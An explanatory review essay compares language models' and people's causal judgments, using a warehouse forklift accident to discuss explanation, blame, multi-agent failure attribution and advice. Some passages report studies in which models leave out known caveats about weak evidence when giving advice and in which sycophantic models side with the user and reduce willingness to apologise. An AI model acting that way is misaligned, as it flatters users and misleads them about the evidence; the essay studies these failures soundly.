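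In this causal chain, the profits come between the new law and the crime. Other participants read a common-cause version, in which the profits led to crime and separately to something else, or a version with only the profits and the crime. Once we know that profits have risen, what raised them should not affect the chance of more crime. But people's ratings were about 9 points higher for the chain than for the common-cause version, and about 7 points higher than for the version with only two events.

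The human result is less certain than it looks. Both differences were statistically significant, but in a Bayesian analysis the data fit "no difference" slightly better. Each participant also read only one version of a story, so nobody gave contradictory answers. The story didn't specify how strong the link from profits to crime was, so readers of the chain may have assumed it was stronger.

Like people, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model called Luminous rated the chain highest. Their average ratings were 67.6 for the chain, 64.9 for the common cause and 55.1 for the two events alone, while people rated the last two about equally. The models' preference for the chain over the common cause was closest to people's when the researchers made the models' answers more random. At the lowest temperature, where answers are least random, GPT-4 had no such preference. These models are now old, and the similarity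 is limited to one comparison.

A more recent study shows that people and models can show the same pattern without sharing a bias. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had people and models test four objects on a machine to find which ones switched it on. The machine needed either all of the active objects together or any one of them. Among people, 34 of 51 found both the objects and the rule when all were needed, compared with 48 of 51 when any one was enough. All six models also did worse when all were needed. GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials when all were needed and in all 24 when one was enough, while DeepSeek's reasoning model succeeded in 8 and 24.

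But even a learner without any bias would need more tests when all the active objects are needed. Trying objects one at a time identifies an active object if one is enough to turn on the machine, but if two are needed, the machine stays off and the learner has to try combinations.

### Seeing causes in uninformative records

Models do much worse when they have to decide from data whether there is a causal link at all. Imagine that 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 who don't take it. The usual measure of the relationship, called contingency, is the difference between the two recovery rates:

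0.40 − 0.40 = 0

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 sets of medical records about a pill, each covering 20 to 100 patients. The records had zero contingency, meaning they gave no reason to think the pill worked. Three models rated the pill's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

| Model | Average rating | Answers of 0 |
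|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Some answers above zero are reasonable. Equal recovery rates among a few dozen patients don't prove that a treatment has no effect, and some of the records concerned drugs known to work, such as paracetamol for fever. The scale also had no negative values, so an unsure model could err only upwards. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* makes the same criticism of experiments on people. But these points hardly justify an average of 75.7, and the models gave slightly higher ratings to invented or unnamed treatments, about which they had no prior knowledge.

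Carro and colleagues think their results support the view that models repeat causal language without understanding it. Their study had no human participants, though. Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) report in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* that people's ratings also tend to be too high when the outcome is just as likely without the supposed cause. According to Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) in *Illusions of causality*, people's error grows when the supposed cause is common, probably because there are more chances for coincidences. In Carro and colleagues' example list of records, 26 of the 32 patients took the medicine, which would encourage this error in people. The models also had to reply with only a number, so they could not work out the two recovery rates in writing.

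In one task from *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) had 100 people and nine models read two ambiguous stories, one about a surge of emails before a promotion decision. They rated how strongly the events were connected from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24, so at least one newer model also rated the events as more connected than people did.

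This question has no exact right answer either, since suggestive timing could justify a rating a little above 4. The models did respond to evidence. GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.55 when the decision came before the emails and rose to 6.98 when records showed direct influence. But its rating for the ambiguous version was much closer to 6.98 than to the midpoint. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the models' average, but it was still 11% above people's.

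Mai and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three small models. When the prompt included a reminder to allow for uncertainty, features associated with weighing evidence and considering other explanations became more active. The researchers then produced similar changes directly, without the reminder. This lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average rating from 5.94 to 4.48 and slightly reduced the quality of its text.

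### Why the results depend on the task

The age of the models can't fully account for the contrast, because GPT-4o explained away more strongly than people but still gave the ambiguous events an average rating of 5.89.

A more likely explanation is that the prompts give the model different information. In the common-effect questions, the prompt states which causes produce the effect, and a model that takes it literally will mostly follow the rules of probability. In the medical records and ambiguous stories, the model has to judge whether there is any link, and the text already suggests one. For example, Carro and colleagues' prompts state that the medicine can potentially resolve the illness immediately.

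Both results could therefore come from the models' tendency to accept causal links that a text states or suggests. This tendency would also fit the earlier finding that GPT models often report links between unrelated events. It would explain the preference for chains too, if a longer account of how something happens makes each step sound more reliable. If this explanation is right, removing the hint from the medical prompts should lower the models' ratings, and mentioning that other causes exist should make them explain away less.

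## What mismatches mean for models that explain, blame or advise

A warehouse closes an aisle to forklifts while staff restock it by hand. Omar is running late and drives a forklift down it anyway, as most late drivers do. Lena steps out from between two racks to fetch a box, which is part of her job, and the forklift breaks her ankle. A light on the rack should have flashed to warn her, but its bulb had failed a week earlier. A worker had reported the failure to Ines, the site manager, but she had not replaced the bulb. If the light had worked, Lena would have waited.

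Lena would also have escaped injury if Omar had kept out of the aisle, or if she had stayed between the racks. Omar's driving, Lena's step and Ines's omission therefore all pass the but-for test. The company might ask a language model to explain the accident to staff, to say who was at fault, or to recommend how to prevent another one. Whether the model should judge causes as people do depends on the task.

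### Explaining: what listeners infer from a named cause

The best argument for matching people concerns explanation, and it has four premises:

1. People who explain an event usually name only one or two of its causes, and they follow regular patterns in choosing them.
2. Listeners expect these patterns and use them to infer things the speaker didn't mention.
3. Listeners make the same inferences when the speaker is a language model.
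4. The model chooses causes in some other way.

If all four are true, the model will mislead people even when every sentence it writes is true. Suppose it tells Lena's colleagues that the accident happened because she stepped out from between the racks. That is correct, but many of them would conclude that she did something unusual or broke a rule.

The experiments on norms support the claim that people choose causes in regular ways. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) tested whether listeners use these regularities. Some of the 154 people in their first experiment watched an animation in which Billy and Suzy enter an office and set off a motion detector, although their boss has told one of them to stay away. Others watched two balls knock a third through a gate. Each of the two had to pass a barrier, one of which stopped most balls while the other let most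 through. In both scenes, some participants saw a version in which the outcome needed both events, and the rest saw one in which either event was enough.

Participants first chose which event better explained the outcome. When the outcome needed both events, 89% chose the abnormal one, compared with 32% when either was enough. They then read that someone had watched a similar scene and said, for example, that the detector went off because Billy entered. This time participants didn't know whom the boss had told to stay away, and they rated whether it was Billy from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). The average was 84.6 when the detector needed two people and 41.4 when one was enough. The results for the balls were similar.

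In the second experiment, 143 people knew which event was abnormal but not whether the outcome needed both. When Ben named the abnormal event, they leaned towards "both" (74.1 out of 100), and when he named the normal one, they leaned towards "either" (27.3). Kirfel and colleagues compare this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. These participants had themselves chosen the abnormal event 87% of the time when the outcome needed both and 33% of the time when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand, then

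P(both needed, given that Ben names the abnormal event) = 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

which is very close to people's answer. For the normal event, the same rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) = 0.16. The article prints 0.275, apparently by mistake, so people drew a weaker conclusion here than the rule supports.

These numbers give a rough idea of how much a mismatch could mislead listeners. Suppose a model names one of two necessary causes at random. If we read the ratings as percentages, listeners would be about 85% sure that the named cause was the abnormal one, but they would be right only half the time.

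The premises about language models are less certain. Ben was a person, and Kirfel and colleagues expect listeners to adjust to what they know about a speaker. If Ben always named the abnormal event, listeners could not learn from his choice whether the outcome needed both events. Regular users might learn a model's habits in the same way, but they would need to see it explain many events they already understood.

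It is also unclear how much current models differ from people in which causes they choose to mention. For most of the causal stories described earlier, researchers asked models whether one event caused the outcome, not which of several events they would mention. The models that ignored norm violations in MoCa were small and are now old. Even a model that chose causes exactly as people do could mislead if it misread which alternative the person asking a "why" question had in mind. GPT-5.2 misread the alternative in about a third of the vignettes in the study by Besch and Gerstenberg.

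### Could the model list every cause?

Even a model that tries to name every cause has to choose among them, because no list is complete. Lena would also have been unhurt if the company had never hired her or had never bought the forklift. Listeners can draw conclusions from which causes the model includes. If it lists Omar's driving, the dead bulb and Lena's step side by side, her colleagues may still think that she did something wrong. How people interpret such lists is an open question. According to the slides for *Causal Inference from Explanation*, Kirfel and colleagues did not consider explanations that name several causes.

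The model can state the facts that listeners would otherwise have to infer. It could write that Omar drove down an aisle closed to forklifts, that the light meant to warn Lena was not working, that she was doing her job as usual, and that she would have been unhurt if Omar had stayed out of the aisle or the light had worked. If the model says all this, it hardly matters which event it calls "the" cause.

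This works when there is room for a few sentences. But an incident form may have a single box for the cause, and a manager may read only the first line of a summary. In those cases the model has to choose one cause, and it should choose the way its readers expect, for the same reason it should use words in their usual sense. This holds even if people's choices aren't the best account of causation.

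A different standard applies when a model explains its own output, because users mainly want to know what it will do next time. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles and answer medical questions, and explain each response. They then gave it new inputs that the explanation should also cover. For summaries, the new outputs contained 81% to 89% of what the explanations led people to expect, compared with 51% to 59% for medical suggestions.

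Such explanations can still help people predict a model's answers. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes/no questions more accurately after reading its explanation of the original answer. When other language models made the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But an explanation that sounds human may not have this benefit. In the film-review study described earlier, edits that better matched the words people had marked as evidence were less likely to change the model's answer.

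### Blaming: duty, breach and causation

Omar's colleagues learn what was unusual from an explanation that names him. He could lose his job if the same sentence appeared in a disciplinary report, so the company needs to know more than which event was unusual.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, divide the question as negligence law does, into whether the person had a duty, whether they breached it, whether the breach made a difference to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. The table applies the first three parts to the warehouse and adds that Omar had skipped that morning's paperwork for the forklift, although the forklift itself was in perfect order.

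| | Duty | Breach? | Made a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar drives down the aisle | Keep out of closed aisles | Yes | Yes |
| Omar skips the paperwork | Fill it in every morning | Yes | No |
| Ines leaves the bulb | Repair reported faults | Yes | Yes |
| Lena steps out | None that she broke | No | Yes |

Someone who asks only "who caused this?" could wrongly count the paperwork against Omar or the step against Lena. Separating causation from breach of duty prevents both mistakes, but it doesn't settle what the duties were. If supervisors had told late drivers to use the aisle, Omar's breach would disappear while the causal facts stayed the same. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty in their simulated incidents, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. A model can't work out the right standard from the causal facts alone, so someone has to choose it and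 publish it with the verdict.

One reason to choose a standard close to ordinary judgment is predictability. Workers can avoid blame only if they can foresee what will attract it, and they know their colleagues' expectations better than they know the standard a model applies. Another reason is legitimacy, since people are more likely to accept a decision against them if they recognise the reasons for it.

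On the other hand, people's causal judgments can depend on things that a fair process would exclude. In Alicke's story about a speeding driver, the driver's reason for hurrying affected whether people named him as the main cause of the crash. When an outcome needs both an action and an omission, people are also more likely to call the action a cause. A model that copied this tendency could be too lenient with Ines, who had a week to replace a bulb. Researchers still dispute whether norm effects are a bias, but people running a disciplinary process can avoid the question by asking about rules and causes separately.

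A model that judges differently from people is not necessarily fairer. The models in the box-lifting experiment blamed the weaker of two contestants who had tried equally hard. If a warehouse used such a model to evaluate workers, it could blame a slow shift on someone who was recovering from an injury but working as hard as everyone else. A company may have reasons to measure output, but it should not present that measure as a judgment of fault.

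In content moderation, statistical and prescriptive norms often conflict. Suppose a forum forbids insults but its regular users often insult each other. They may see nothing wrong with an insult that starts a quarrel, and a model trained to agree with them would allow it. The published rule is the better standard because newcomers can read it in advance. Ordinary judgment still matters where the rule is vague, such as whether a sarcastic remark counts as an insult.

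Courts also rely on ordinary judgment when they decide whether someone took reasonable care. A model that accurately predicted jurors' answers could help a lawyer prepare a case, but it would not have a jury's authority, which comes partly from jurors being citizens who have heard both sides and answer for their decision.

### Finding the faulty agent in a team

Some of the most direct evidence about blame in working systems comes from teams of AI agents, which developers build to divide up a task such as researching a question on the web. When a team fails, the developers want to know which agent went wrong and at what step, a problem called failure attribution.

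*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, using logs of failed runs from 127 systems. The best method in the paper named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results with GPT-4o, an old model. Its method traces how errors spread through a run, selects up to four suspect steps, and asks the model whether correcting each one would have saved the run. In runs by a hand-designed team, it found the right agent 74% of the time and the right step 33% of the time. In runs by automatically designed teams, the figures were 67% for the agent and 50% for the step.

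These scores depend on what counts as the right step. Who&When uses this rule:

faulty step = the earliest step i such that correcting step i would have made the run succeed

The Who&When rule is the but-for test with a preference for the earliest cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 5. The Who&When rule selects step 3. Chen and colleagues select step 5, because the run could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job.

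The two rules would also give different answers for the warehouse. Ines's failure to replace the bulb is the earliest event on the list, and Omar was the last person to neglect a duty. Each rule suits a different repair. A developer who wants fewer invented facts should start at step 3, and one who wants a reliable checker should start at step 5.

Even experts who read the same log often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every such step in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Some of this disagreement could mean that one expert was stricter than another, since each could mark as many steps as they liked. The paper concludes that a failure can have several valid attributions, and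 that models look worse than they are when a benchmark accepts only one. It also tested six models on ranking steps by how many experts had marked them, and most clearly beat a random ordering.

There may not always be a single agent and a single step behind a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) scores the responsible agent and the faulty step separately, because the agent responsible for a failure need not be the one that took the faulty step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "diffuse causation", where harm results from many actions that were each reasonable, so only the whole group can be responsible.

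Models that copy people's habits could become worse at attributing failures. When people imagine how an outcome could have been different, they often change the latest of several independent events, and in some causal structures they also judge that event to be more of a cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause". An agent that reports a wrong total may only be repeating a figure that another agent got wrong twenty steps earlier.

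Language models have their own tendencies that need checking, such as blaming someone who is innocent. Du and Chen simulated accidents in a robot-run facility, modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents, and asked older open-weight models who was to blame. In accidents where nobody was at fault, the models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another set, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered it to stop. The models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of suspects included the one who should have given the order.

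Du and Chen's method made no errors on these accidents, but the answers it was scored against came from the same kind of causal calculation that the method performs. The result is therefore a good check of the software but weak evidence that people would accept its verdicts. The models' failures are more informative. An accident form that offers the model only "driver" and "pedestrian" would leave Ines out, so the company should list everyone who had a duty to act and include the option that nobody was at fault.

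### Advising: what to change next

The best intervention does not always target the person most at fault. Suppose each of the warehouse's 20 drivers takes the forbidden shortcut ten times a month. Dismissing Omar would prevent at most 10 of the 200 dangerous trips, and fewer if his replacement also takes the shortcut. A gate that stops nine trips in ten would prevent 180. So the explanation for staff should mention Omar and the light, the finding of fault should name Omar and Ines, and the advice should prioritize a gate over punishing either of them.

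People's habits of imagining alternatives could get in the way here. They readily undo a controllable choice such as Omar's, but are less likely to think of changing a delivery schedule that makes drivers late every day, because it is routine. An adviser that matched them would overlook the schedule too. Models also have some weaknesses to a greater degree than people do. A model that favours inaction might advise against closing the aisle until the light works. One that strongly discounts one cause after finding another might stop looking for a broken light once it learns about the forklift, although the two problems probably occur together in a badly run warehouse.

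Good advice also depends on knowing how strong the evidence is. Suppose warehouses with gates have 40% fewer accidents than those without. The gates may be responsible, but warehouses that can afford gates may also be newer, quieter or better staffed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models mention such problems, using six scenarios about companies that adopt AI. In one, the adopters have 15% lower labour costs but also differ from other companies in size and industry.

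Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each answered every scenario ten times in two forms. One form asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, and the other gave the same figures but asked for advice on a management decision. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the evidence, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group.

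| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | After a prompt to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the cautious responses in the advice column came from one scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge the matter. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious.

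For the last column, Okumura asked for advice again in new conversations and added one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Caution now appeared in between 71.4% (Gemini) and 100% (GPT 5.5) of the responses that had lacked it. The models could evidently identify the problems, but in these cases they had not mentioned them until prompted.

The wording of the prompts creates part of the contrast. Both the academic question and the follow-up included an instruction to think about causal relationships, and the request for advice did not. Okumura didn't test a neutral follow-up such as "please think again". The prompts were all in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models tested, scored the responses. Okumura checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for that model's own advice.

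There was also no human comparison. Consultants who want to please a client may leave out the same warnings, and a model that matched them would then be just as misleading. Advice should be judged by whether the evidence supports it. The warehouse manager could ask about the evidence for gates separately, before asking for help with the proposal.

### Siding with the person who asks

Advice can also go wrong because a model is given only one side of the story. Suppose Omar asks a chatbot whether he owes Lena an apology. He will probably mention the deadline, the broken light and the other drivers who take the same shortcut. Lena would tell the story differently, and the model might then give a different answer. In the study described earlier, about a quarter of the models' verdicts changed when researchers retold posts from the Reddit forum about bad behaviour from another point of view.

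In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that advice from a sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with the user, left participants less willing to take steps to repair a conflict than advice from a less agreeable model. The sycophantic model's responses were also less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may explain the effect, but they examined it only in an exploratory analysis.

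Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its responses higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. Users' approval is therefore a poor test of this kind of advice, and developers who train models on approval could make the problem worse. The study measured what people intended to do, so it doesn't show how many would have refused to apologise in practice.

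Matching human judgments would not solve this either, since Omar's friends might take his side too. A useful reply would tell him that he wasn't responsible for the light but did choose to drive down the aisle. It would also ask how the accident looks to Lena, who followed the rules and can't walk.

### Predicting a judgment without sharing it

A model can predict people's judgments without having to share them. To explain the accident well, it needs to predict what Lena's colleagues will infer from its explanation. To advise the company, it may need to predict that staff will resent a punishment for Omar alone.

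*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* tests whether a model can predict people's judgments, and MoCa tests whether it shares them. A model that scores high on the first could help someone plan how to announce a decision, but the score would be little evidence that the model should make the decision itself.

If a model writes that Omar caused the accident, the manager can't tell whether the model is predicting what staff will think, applying the company's rules or reporting which event made the difference, so the manager should ask for each separately. A useful prediction would give the share of staff who would name Omar, such as 70%.

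Researchers could test whether a model keeps the questions apart by changing a detail that affects how much people blame Omar but not whether he broke the company's rules. In one version of the story, he is late because he was helping a colleague, and in the other because he was buying drugs. If people blame him more in the second version, the model should predict more blame, but its answers on whether he broke the rule on closed aisles and whether that made a difference to Lena should stay the same.
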